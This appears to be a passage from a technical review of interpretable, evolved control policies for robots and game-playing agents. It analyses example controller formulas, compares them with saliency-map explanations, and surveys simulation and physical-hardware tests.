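Videau's hopper has three motors, so its controller is three formulas. With rounded constants and names in place of numbers, they are

$$\text{hip}=\sin(e^{h})$$

$$\text{knee}=-6.26\,\bigl(p+\sin(u+p)\bigr)$$

$$\text{foot}=\sin\Bigl(\sin p-\sin h-k\bigl(d-\ln(|hu|+0.0001)-5.86\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The names again follow the order of readings in Bullet's source code. The positions of the hip and knee joints are $h$ and $k$, which the simulator scales so that each joint's limits are −1 and 1. The body's forward or backward tilt is $p$, in radians, and $u$ is 0.3 times the forward speed in metres per second. The reading $d$ gives the direction of a distant target. The simulator also clips motor commands to the range from −1 to 1.

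The formulas have 31 nodes in total when written as trees. They use five of the 15 available readings and leave out the height of the body, the speeds of the joints and the foot's ground-contact sensor. One of the five, $d$, is probably useless. The hopper cannot turn sideways and its target is straight ahead, so $d$ should be almost exactly zero while the robot is upright.

The hip formula depends only on the hip's own position:

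| Hip position $h$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip command | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

The command is positive throughout, so the hip motor always pushes the same way and only the strength changes. To see this from the code, a reader has to know the range of $h$ and work out the values.

For small angles and speeds, the knee command is close to $-12.5p-6.26u$, so it opposes both tilt and forward motion. The coefficients are so large that the motor works almost like a switch. It reaches full force at a tilt of less than 5 degrees if the robot isn't moving forward, or at about half a metre per second if the robot is upright. At one metre per second, the motor stays at full force until the body has tilted about 4 degrees in the direction that offsets the speed term. The force then weakens and reverses at nearly 9 degrees.

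The foot formula is much harder to understand. The sign of the knee's effect depends on the logarithm, which depends on the product of hip position and speed. When the robot stands still, that product is zero and the term with $k$ is about $-3.35k$. At one metre per second with the hip at 0.3, the term is about $+3.45k$. At that hip position, the sign changes at only 3 centimetres per second, so the logarithm acts as a rough detector of movement. But the product also passes through zero whenever the hip swings through its central position, and the sign flips briefly there too.

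The outer sine also means that bending the knee does not always make the foot push harder. When the robot moves as above, a larger knee reading strengthens the foot command until the reading reaches about 0.5, and then weakens it.

A patient reader can learn from the formulas which sensors matter, how the hip behaves, and which way the knee motor reacts to tilt. The reader still can't tell whether the robot hops or stands still, as some of Videau's other evolved hoppers do. That depends on the weight of each part, the strength of each motor and the grip of the foot, which the formulas don't include.

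### Checking an author's reading

Most of the evidence that evolved policies are readable comes from the researchers who evolved them. Nadizar and colleagues explained their robot controllers by examining the small graphs that evolution produced. Wilson's group did the same with its Atari players. Berghegger and colleagues write that their agent's behaviour could be fully explained "with expert knowledge". That condition is important because the available experts are usually the people who built the system.

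These readings share two weaknesses. The authors choose which program to present, and they naturally choose one that makes sense. They have also usually seen the controller in action, so they know what their explanation has to account for. It is much easier to find a crouching punch in a Kung-Fu Master program after watching the player perform one.

A reading of a program becomes stronger evidence when it leads to a prediction that could fail. For example, if $d$ is useless in the hopper's third line, deleting it should leave the robot's movement unchanged, which anyone with the code and the simulator could check.

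*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that fits compact tree programs to trained networks. The paper uses the trees to find Atari policies that pursued the wrong goal, then edits the trees to correct them. In Pong, for instance, a player can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually line up. The scores look fine until the opponent moves differently. Someone who spots the wrong variable in the tree can replace it and see whether play changes as expected.

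A successful edit shows that the reader understood at least the part they changed. However, these trees were imitations of networks, and the researchers who developed the method again did the reading and editing themselves.

### What a saliency map leaves out

The usual alternative to a readable policy is a neural network with a saliency map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues made such maps for Atari players by blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changed. For a patch centred on the pixel at $(i,j)$, the saliency is

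$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert \pi(I)-\pi(I'_{ij})\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the original frame, $I'_{ij}$ is the frame with the blurred patch, and $\pi$ gives the network's scores for the possible actions. Repeating this across the screen produces a map that is bright wherever blurring changed the scores a lot.

The squared difference records the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose two Pong players both read the height of the ball, $b$, and of their own paddle, $p$. The first scores "up" as $b-p$ and "down" as $p-b$, so it moves towards the ball. The second swaps these scores, so it moves away from the ball. Suppose also that the ball is at 0.7 and the paddle at 0.4, and that blurring the ball makes both players read its height as 0.5.

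| Player | Up, down (original) | Up, down (ball blurred) | Saliency of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the ball | 0.3, −0.3 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.04 |
| Moves away from the ball | −0.3, 0.3 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.04 |

The first player returns the ball and the second misses it, but their maps are identical. Both maps highlight the ball because it matters to the decision.

A map that kept the direction of each change would distinguish these two players, but it would still describe only one frame. In the hopper's third formula, the knee's effect reverses between standing and moving, which a map of a single moment could not show. Someone who watched enough maps alongside the play might work it out. Wilson accepts that observation and expertise can sometimes show how a network uses the information it attends to.

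People may see a highlighted area in a saliency map and invent an explanation for it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use these maps for game-playing networks and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They proposed testing the explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, for example, a map may highlight a tunnel that the ball has cut through the wall of bricks, which suggests that the network has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow when a researcher moves the tunnel to the other side of the screen, but they found that it did not reliably do so. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses about a policy, not to confirm them.

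### Explanations compared with the real computation

It is hard to check whether a saliency map correctly explains a neural network's behavior, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. An evolved program does provide one, and *Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies* makes use of this on three Atari games.

The study used genetic programming to build players as graphs. A size limit kept the graphs small, and their nodes were simple image operations that a person would already know. The group then explained the players in two ways. It applied common explainability techniques, which treat the player as a black box, and it read the player's actual computational graph of the operations that turn the screen into a joystick move.

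The group concludes that the graph gave a more complete view of how the player makes decisions and made it possible to fully understand players with competitive scores. In *Interpretable Control Policies*, a talk on the same line of work, Nadizar (2025) makes the stronger claim that readable policies outperform the conventional techniques at revealing what a controller "really does".

The earlier example of a four-pixel game shows what a graph can add to a saliency map. The player compares the average brightness of the left and right halves of the screen and moves towards the brighter half, where the enemy is. A saliency map of one frame would highlight the enemy. The program also shows that the player responds only to brightness and doesn't identify enemies. A reader can therefore predict that it would also move towards an explosion or a bright bonus, even before either has appeared.

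The graph's advantage in this comparison is unsurprising, because it contains every step of the decision by definition, while the other techniques can only sample the player's behaviour from outside. The result is still a useful check on those techniques, since it shows that they miss things even when the policy is simple. They could easily miss more in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

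The study is weaker evidence that the graphs are easy to understand. A complete explanation can still be too much for most readers to follow, and the people who judged the graphs had designed the system that produced them. Fully understanding the three players also depended on the limit that kept them small. Kelly and Heywood's Ms. Pac-Man champion was just as open to inspection, but it had 111 teams of programs.

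### Tests with other people

A test of whether people understand a policy needs a task with a right answer, such as predicting the policy's next action in a given situation or finding a fault that researchers have planted in it. Researchers can record both how often people are right and how long they take.

A few such tests have used policies that did not come from evolution. Silva and colleagues trained tree policies with gradients and asked people to work with a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. The tree and the rule list were significantly more interpretable than the network. This agrees with the ranking Kohler's group got from running time and memory.

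Greydanus and colleagues tested their saliency maps on 31 students, who watched videos of two game-playing networks. One network played normally, while the other relied on hints that the researchers had hidden in the picture during training. When asked which had the more robust strategy, 11 students correctly picked the normal network after watching the plain videos. With saliency maps added, 18 did, and the other 13 picked the wrong network or could not tell. The maps helped some students identify the network that relied on hints, even though a map cannot show how a network uses its input.

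The main studies of evolved controllers do not test how well outside engineers can predict a controller's actions or how quickly they can find a fault in it, although a lesser-known study may. Nor does anyone seem to have compared such engineers with people given a neural network and a saliency map for the same task. The closest study is probably the review of MLES programs by 20 students, who said they understood the code but did not have to prove it.

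A good test would also need questions that can't all be answered correctly with one simple guess. If an experimenter asked which way the hopper's hip motor will push, anyone who had noticed that it always pushes the same way would get every answer right, even if they had no idea how the foot works. Each score should be compared with the score a reader could get from such a guess.

The *Interpretable Control Competition* (2025), a contest at an evolutionary computation conference, ranks controllers from many groups. Each entry gets two ranks, apparently one for performance and one for interpretability, and the overall result is their geometric mean. An entry that comes first on one list and ninth on the other gets $\sqrt{1\times 9}=3$, which beats an entry in fourth place on both. The contest can therefore reward a controller that is excellent in one respect and poor in the other, but it at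 least compares the programs in a way that their authors do not control.

### Different readers and different policies

One reason there is no standard test may be that people disagree about what is readable. Nadizar considers interpretability subjective and dependent on the user and the task. A control engineer may find $-12.5p-6.26u$ clear and a chain of ten "ifs" tedious, while a games programmer may prefer the "ifs". Someone who wants to know why a robot fell over also needs something different from someone who has to approve it for factory use.

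The doctoral thesis *Towards Bio-Inspired Interpretable Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (Nadizar, 2024) deals with the disagreement by involving the user in the search. The software shows the user two formulas at a time and asks which is simpler. A neural network learns from the answers to estimate how readable that person would find any formula, and evolution uses the estimate as a second objective alongside accuracy. Marco Virgolin and colleagues, who introduced the system in 2021, tested it with 61 people and found that the learned estimates could differ greatly between users and that people tended to prefer the formulas made with their own feedback.

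These studies test evolved formulas with people, but the formulas predict values in a dataset and do not control anything. Preferring a formula is also different from being able to use it correctly.

Nadizar and Wilson give the reader a choice of controllers. They use quality-diversity search, the family of methods that includes MAP-Elites, to find many good solutions that differ from one another. In Videau's hopper experiments, the grid sorted programs by how the robot moved. Nadizar and Wilson also sort programs by the structure of their graphs. For instance, a grid might have a row for each number of sensors and a column for each number of functions.

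At the end, the user has the best controller from each cell instead of a single winner. Someone who understands joint angles better than speeds can look for a controller that uses mainly joint angles. Nadizar also argues that having several different policies helps people understand the problem by giving them several perspectives on it. For example, body tilt is probably essential to the task if every successful hopper in the grid uses it, while a reading that only one hopper uses, such as the direction of a target, is probably an accident of the search.

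The method has drawbacks. Reading ten programs takes longer than reading one, and nobody will read most of the programs in a large grid. People may also pick the controller that best fits their existing beliefs about the task, whether or not their explanation of the controller is right. However, Nadizar and Wilson also use the search to get less fragile policies.

### Readable code and unforeseen behaviour

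A sceptic could object that nobody can foresee what the robot will do even when every line of its program is clear, as with the hopper controller. The objection applies even to much simpler formulas, including the invented pole controller $a=2\theta+\dot\theta$.

Suppose that one unit of push accelerates the cart by $c$ metres per second squared. For a pole of length $l$ with its weight at the tip, and for small angles, the motion is roughly

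$$l\,\ddot\theta=g\,\theta-c\,(2\theta+\dot\theta)=(g-2c)\,\theta-c\,\dot\theta$$

where $g$ is 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity. If $2c$ is greater than $g$, any lean shrinks and the pole settles upright. If $2c$ is smaller, the lean grows until the pole falls. A cart with $c=6$ keeps the pole up. If someone loads the cart so that the same push gives only $c=4$, the pole falls, although the program has not changed. A person who had read only the program could not have known which would happen, because $c$ is a property of the cart.

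For the pole, a page of algebra is enough to understand the controller. A walking robot is much harder to analyse because its motion changes abruptly each time a foot hits the ground. Nadizar makes a similar point about robots made of soft blocks that stretch and squeeze. Keeping a controller small enough to inspect works for a simple robot, but it becomes more difficult when many soft parts affect one another and much of the behaviour comes from the body.

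Definitions of interpretability tend to leave out how a policy behaves over many steps. Saulières calls a policy inherently understandable if its form is enough to explain each decision, and treats explaining a sequence of interactions with the environment as a separate task. An evolved controller can fully meet this definition and still behave unexpectedly after 200 steps, because each decision depends on where the previous ones have taken the robot.

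The objection is a good reason not to assume that a short program is safe. It is a less convincing reason to prefer a neural network, whose behaviour depends on the body just as much and whose decisions are harder to follow. A readable program can also be combined with a model of the physics, as Bastani's group did to prove that a small decision tree would keep a pole stable near the upright position. Anyone who knows $c$ can do the equivalent for the pole controller above in one line.

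For larger controllers, the practical benefit may come mostly after something has gone wrong. In the obstacle-course graph, the routing programs show which group of movements was controlling the runner when it got stuck, even though nobody has explained the movements. If the hopper's leg shakes, an engineer can see that the knee motor goes from full force in one direction to full force in the other when the tilt changes by only about 9 degrees. The engineer could first try replacing 6.26 with a smaller number.

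## Tests under changed conditions and on physical machines

Almost all of the controllers described so far ran only in software, usually in the same simulator that scored them during evolution. A physical robot has worn joints and noisy sensors, and the floor under it may be more slippery than the simulated one. Evolved programs have coped with changed conditions mainly when their training included similar changes. Only one of the main robot control studies tested an evolved program on a real machine, a pole on a cart. Engineers who study fluid flow have done more physical testing, evolving controllers directly on laboratory equipment.

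### Eight controllers from one batch of data

In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) compared eight ways to design a controller for a simulated cart-pole. Every method used the same batch of 10,000 recorded transitions and could not try actions on the simulator that had produced them. Most used a world model learned from the batch. The researchers then ran the finished controllers on the original simulator.

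Two of the methods, the linear quadratic regulator and the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, come from classical control theory. A linear quadratic regulator acts on a weighted sum of the readings, using the weights that are best for a linear approximation of the physics. A PID controller responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The group tuned its PID controller by hand. Other methods used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a set of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. The fuzzy rules in the table are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. The scores are average penalties, so lower is better.

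| Controller | World model | Original simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quadratic regulator | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| PID | 2.03 | 3.04 |
| Evolved equation | 1.88 | 2.71 |
| Evolved fuzzy rules | 1.81 | 2.80 |
| Fuzzy rules, tuned by particle swarm | 1.82 | 2.69 |
| Neural network, tuned by particle swarm | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Neural network that estimates the value of actions | 2.71 | 5.4 |
| Planner that searches the world model before every action | 1.25 | 4.20 |

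All eight did worse on the original simulator. The planner had the best score on the world model and the second worst on the simulator, because it chose every action by searching a model that contained errors. Since an episode with the pole upright incurs a penalty of at most about 3.2, the planner must have let the pole fall at least some of the time.

The evolved equation's penalty rose by 0.83, compared with 1.00 for the swarm-tuned network and 0.78 for the linear regulator. The move worsened the equation's performance about as much as that of the other good controllers, and its final penalty was only 4% lower than the network's. These penalties are not comparable with those in the 2017 cart-pole study by Hein's group, because they are about a tenth as large even though the published reward, horizon and discount are the same.

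One of the evolved equations is

$$a = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\dot\theta + \rho + 0.94\,\dot\rho$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the pole and $\rho$ is the position of the cart. The linear regulator is $38.8\,\theta+10.1\,\dot\theta+2.8\,\rho+3.9\,\dot\rho$. In both, the weight on the angle is between three and four times the weight on its rate of change. Evolution found much the same controller as a textbook method that needs far less computation.

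The group also changed the cart's target position after 200 steps, and both the evolved equation and the PID controller moved the cart to the new position. This is a mild test, because if a controller measures the cart's position from the target, moving the target has the same effect as moving the cart.

### A cart-pole built from cheap parts

Hein and colleagues then used genetic programming on a physical cart-pole. An inexpensive ultrasonic sensor measured the cart's position, and a low-cost sensor measured the pole's angle. Both sensors were noisy, and the system had to estimate speeds from changes in position. To compensate, the group gave the programs the last ten values of five quantities (angle, position, the speed of each, and the action), for 50 inputs in total.

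The training data were about 17,000 transitions, recorded while a person drove the cart with a game pad. The group trained neural networks on these data to predict how the cart and pole would move, then evolved equations on that world model. One result was

$$a = \rho_{t-7}+\dot\rho_{t-1}+25\,\theta_t-\frac{\theta_{t-9}}{\dot\theta_{t-8}+0.65}$$

where $\theta_{t-9}$ is the angle nine steps ago. The fraction looks odd, but when the pole is moving slowly it is close to $1.54\,\theta_{t-9}$. The last two terms are then

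$$25\,\theta_t-1.54\,\theta_{t-9}=23.46\,\theta_t+1.54\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-9})$$

The term in brackets is the change in angle over the last nine steps, which is a steadier measure of the pole's speed than the difference between two consecutive noisy readings. The equation therefore depends on the same four quantities as the simulated controller.

The group reports that its first attempt produced a controller that balanced the pole, and a video shows it working. The paper does not say how many trials were run, how long the pole stayed up or how it responded to a push. It also reports no test of a neural network or a linear regulator on the same cart. The experiment is good evidence that an engineer can use this method to turn recorded data into a controller that works on a physical machine, but not that the method is reliable or better than the alternatives.

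There are earlier examples. The group cites work from 2005 by Kamio and Iba, who combined genetic programming and reinforcement learning for real robots.

### A smoother law for a robot arm

In *Optimal control via reinforcement learning with symbolic policy approximation*, Kubalík, Alibekov and Babuška (2017) used genetic programming to fix a problem that would matter on a real motor. They worked in simulation with a one-joint robot arm, where the policy sets the motor's voltage between −10 and 10 to bring the arm to a target angle.

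The original policy, from a study involving Delft University of Technology, stored the best voltage for 361 combinations of angle and speed in a table and interpolated between them. The best voltage changes abruptly from one limit to the other across a narrow band of states, and interpolation left ripples in that band. When the arm passed through these ripples, the voltage oscillated, a fault known as chattering.

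The group used genetic programming to fit a formula to the band, and weighted errors at the target ten times as heavily as errors elsewhere. Outside the band, the policy applies full voltage. Fitting the formula this way is imitation, which did badly in the 2017 experiments by Hein's group, but here the formula had to copy only part of a policy with two inputs.

The formulas had an average return of −342.37 over 100 starting states for each of three target angles, compared with −342.33 for the table. A third policy, which computed the best voltage at each step from the learned state values, had an average return of −343.77. The average distance from the target over a whole run, including the approach, was 0.20 radians for both the formulas and the table.

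The evidence for smoothness is a plot of one typical run, in which the voltage oscillates when the table is used but not when the formula is. Kubalík and colleagues give no measure of smoothness across all the runs. They also chose the formulas by hand from repeated searches, and each target angle needs its own formula.

### A drone among trees

The drone study also ran only in simulation. Szolc, Desnos and Kryjak (2024), in *Tangled Program Graphs as an alternative to DRL-based control algorithms for UAVs*, compared program graphs with PPO at flying through a forest. The only input was a set of distances from a LiDAR sensor, which measures them with laser beams. The drone was a point that moved in two dimensions with limited speed and acceleration, and the trees were circles. At each step, the policy chose one of ten speeds in one of four directions.

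The table gives the percentage of flights that reached the far side.

| Training forest | Test forest | Program graph | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trees | 50 trees | 90 | 93 |
| 100 trees | 100 trees | 92 | 83 |
| 100 trees | 50 trees | 97 | 93 |
| 50 trees | 100 trees | 53 | 72 |
| half the forest moving | half the forest moving | 65 | 83 |

The graph's performance fell much more than PPO's in a forest denser than the one used for training. Szolc and colleagues explain that the graph tended to dodge trees on one side. This did little harm with 50 trees, but with 100 it dodged so often that it left the permitted area. The graph trained with 100 trees could handle both forests.

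In the forest with moving trees, the group tried 12 combinations of evolutionary settings and compared the best graph with PPO. The success rate ranged from 12% to 65%. When the group lowered the probability that a mutated connection leads straight to an action from 0.5 to 0.3, the success rate fell from 55% to 12%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since results can differ a lot between training runs.

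The group saw no obvious reason for the graph's poor result with moving trees. They say the graph is easier to explain than a neural network because a person can trace the steps behind an action, but they do not report tracing any. Tracing them here would have been a good test of whether a readable policy helps its designers find a fault.

They also argue that graphs need less computation and memory than neural networks, but they did not measure the running time, memory or energy use of either controller. They leave running a graph on a small processor aboard a drone to future work. Desnos and colleagues had already run the same software library on a low-power embedded chip to measure how well training scaled across its cores.

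### A walking robot that loses a leg

Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, worked entirely in simulation, using a model of the Laikago, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. At a random moment, every motor in one randomly chosen leg goes limp, and no sensor reports the failure. The robot should keep walking at 1 metre per second without falling.

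Their method evolves linear programs whose registers keep their values from one time step to the next, so a program can compare the present with the past. The main program can also call as many as six evolved functions, each of which runs only if one number is smaller than another. The program can therefore switch to different instructions after a leg fails.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t=1-2\,|v_t-1|-\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert$$

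where $v_t$ is the forward speed and the last term penalises sudden changes in the motor commands. A robot that stands still gets $1-2=-1$ per step, so this return does not favour standing still as the hopper's did. But evolution also selected for the number of steps before a fall, which does. The group therefore gave zero on both measures to any program that survived for more than 400 steps with a return below 50.

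It took 20 evolutionary runs to find a program that walked smoothly and could cope with the failure of any leg. In tests of 100 episodes per leg, this program was the only controller that generally stayed upright whichever leg failed, although it had trouble moving forward after losing the front left one. An ordinary neural network coped only with the loss of the back right leg. An LSTM, a network with memory, walked only while all four legs worked.

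The networks may have been weak baselines. Kelly and colleagues trained them with a version of the random search by Mania and colleagues, and report that PPO did much worse, but don't give its scores. Training also stopped at a million episodes for lack of time. *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024) describes tests of a later learned controller on a physical four-legged robot, the SOLO8, in three leg conditions. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) cites several other learned controllers for the same problem.

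Leg failures occurred throughout the evolved walker's training, so the tests do not show whether it could handle a new kind of fault. A second simulated task, a cart-pole made by the group, gives clearer evidence. Its track can tilt by up to 15 degrees, its motor can weaken to half strength or double, and its joint can become stiffer. Programs evolved on an ordinary cart-pole did not cope with any of these changes, and neither did LSTMs trained on one.

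When training included the changes, the evolved programs balanced the pole for nearly all of the 1,000 steps after sudden changes and did better than the LSTMs. With gradual changes, the best LSTM did at least as well as the programs on every version of the task and better on the tilting track. The training conditions mattered more than the choice between a program and a network. Training on several versions of an Atari game likewise exposes a policy to variation before it is tested. In preliminary tests, adding noise and hiding some of the readings during evolution helped programs handle changes that were absent from their training.

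One of the evolved cart-pole programs has only four lines:

```
s0 ← a × s2 + action
s1 ← s0 + s1 + b × action + V·obs
s2 ← s0 + c × s1
action ← s0 + W·obs
```

Here `V·obs` and `W·obs` are weighted sums of the four readings, and `action` on the right-hand side is the previous push. The second line adds to `s1` at every step, so `s1` is a running total. The group shows that the program is a generalised PID controller. On a tilted track, the angle reading for a balanced pole is no longer zero, and the running total lets the program build up a correction for this steady offset.

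The walking program is under 40 lines long but much harder to follow. It reduces 37 readings to one weighted sum and compares that sum with two thresholds that rise and fall rhythmically. The comparisons have only four possible outcomes, and the pattern of outcomes changes when a leg fails. The group suspects that this change triggers the robot's response, but leaves a full analysis to future work.

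### Evolution on the machine itself

A million ten-second episodes would take almost four months of continuous walking on one real robot, and the robot would fall constantly while running early programs. Experiments on air and water flow are better suited to evolution on real equipment, since a bad controller usually does no harm beyond a few seconds of poor measurements.

*Closed-loop control of an experimental mixing layer using machine learning control* (2014) applied genetic programming to a physical experiment in which two streams of fluid mix. *Closed-loop separation control over a sharp edge ramp using Genetic Programming* (2015) explains the general procedure, in which each candidate formula controls the flow in real time while a computer measures the result. When evolution ends, the engineers disconnect the learning system and keep the best formula. *Drag reduction of a car model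 by linear genetic programming control* (2016) uses register programs in the same way to reduce the air resistance of a model car.

Measuring fitness on the physical machine avoids the gap between simulator and machine. According to *Feedback Control of Turbulent Shear Flows by Genetic Programming* (2015), the evolved laws consistently beat optimised comparison controls, and one used a mechanism the researchers had not expected. *Jet mixing optimization using machine learning control* (2018) refers to dozens of related studies with similar settings, some on physical flows and some in simulation.

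These experiments are the strongest evidence that genetic programming works on real equipment. They are less useful for comparing it with deep reinforcement learning, because the usual alternative in this field is a fixed actuation pattern that ignores the sensors. The 2015 study leaves using the evolved laws to learn about the flow as the next step, so the laws' success on the equipment did not depend on anyone understanding them.

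### Checks before deployment

An engineer can check a readable formula for problems before switching a machine on. Industry already relies on simple controllers. Hein and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, which found that 97% of the regulatory controllers had a PID structure.

One such check is to look for extreme inputs that make the formula fail. The equation for the physical cart divides by $0.65+\dot\theta_{t-8}$, so the command becomes enormous when $\dot\theta_{t-8}$ is close to $-0.65$. In the group's world model, $\dot\theta$ is the change in angle per step. If the unit is radians, the pole would have to turn 37 degrees in one step, which is unlikely unless a sensor fails. If the unit is degrees, it could happen in ordinary use. The hardware description includes neither the unit nor a check of the denominator,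 but an engineer could quickly find the problem and add a limit.

Another check is whether the machine will settle at its target. One of the formulas for the robot arm, with a target angle of $\alpha=-1.05$ radians, is

$$u=1.82\,\alpha^2-21.83\,\alpha-18.25\,\sin(\sin\alpha+51.60)-1.82\,\dot\alpha-20.19$$

where $u$ is the motor voltage. At the target the arm should be still, so the motor has to cancel gravity exactly. With the published mass, length and motor constants, this takes 3.48 volts. The formula gives −3.48 volts, which is the right strength in the wrong direction. As printed, the equations would leave the arm about 13 degrees from its target. The likeliest explanation is a slip in the printed sign for gravity or in the description of how the angle is measured, because reversing gravity makes the formula hold the arm where it should.

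The formula also corrects small errors. If the arm moves 0.01 radians past the target, the voltage changes by about 0.34 volts in the direction that brings it back, while the change in gravity's pull is equivalent to only 0.02 volts. The term with $\dot\alpha$ opposes motion, so small swings die out. This analysis holds for either sign of gravity but doesn't cover large swings that push the motor to its limit. Kubalík and colleagues propose a formal stability analysis as future work. Bastani's group proved stability for a small decision tree, but neither the tree nor its teacher policy was evolved.

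Short programs can also run on cheap processors. The walking program has 608 parameters and executes at most 2,080 arithmetic operations per step, compared with more than 5,000 for the ordinary network and 18,000 for the LSTM. The four-line cart-pole program needs 25, compared with more than 2,000 and 9,000 for the networks. Kelly and colleagues counted these operations but did not time the controllers on a robot's processor. At 100 decisions per second, the walking LSTM would need about two million operations per second, which many inexpensive chips can manage. The saving would matter more on a very small chip, or if the alternative were a network that processes camera images.

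Aircraft are an obvious use for controllers that an engineer can check in advance. Dracopoulos (2007), in *Autolanding of commercial aircrafts by genetic programming*, evolved a landing controller and tested it successfully under wind disturbances, but only in simulation with a linearised aircraft model. In 2023, Wilson presented an evolved policy for aircraft taxiing from a paper then under review. The paper does not appear to have been published, so there are no results to compare with the other studies.
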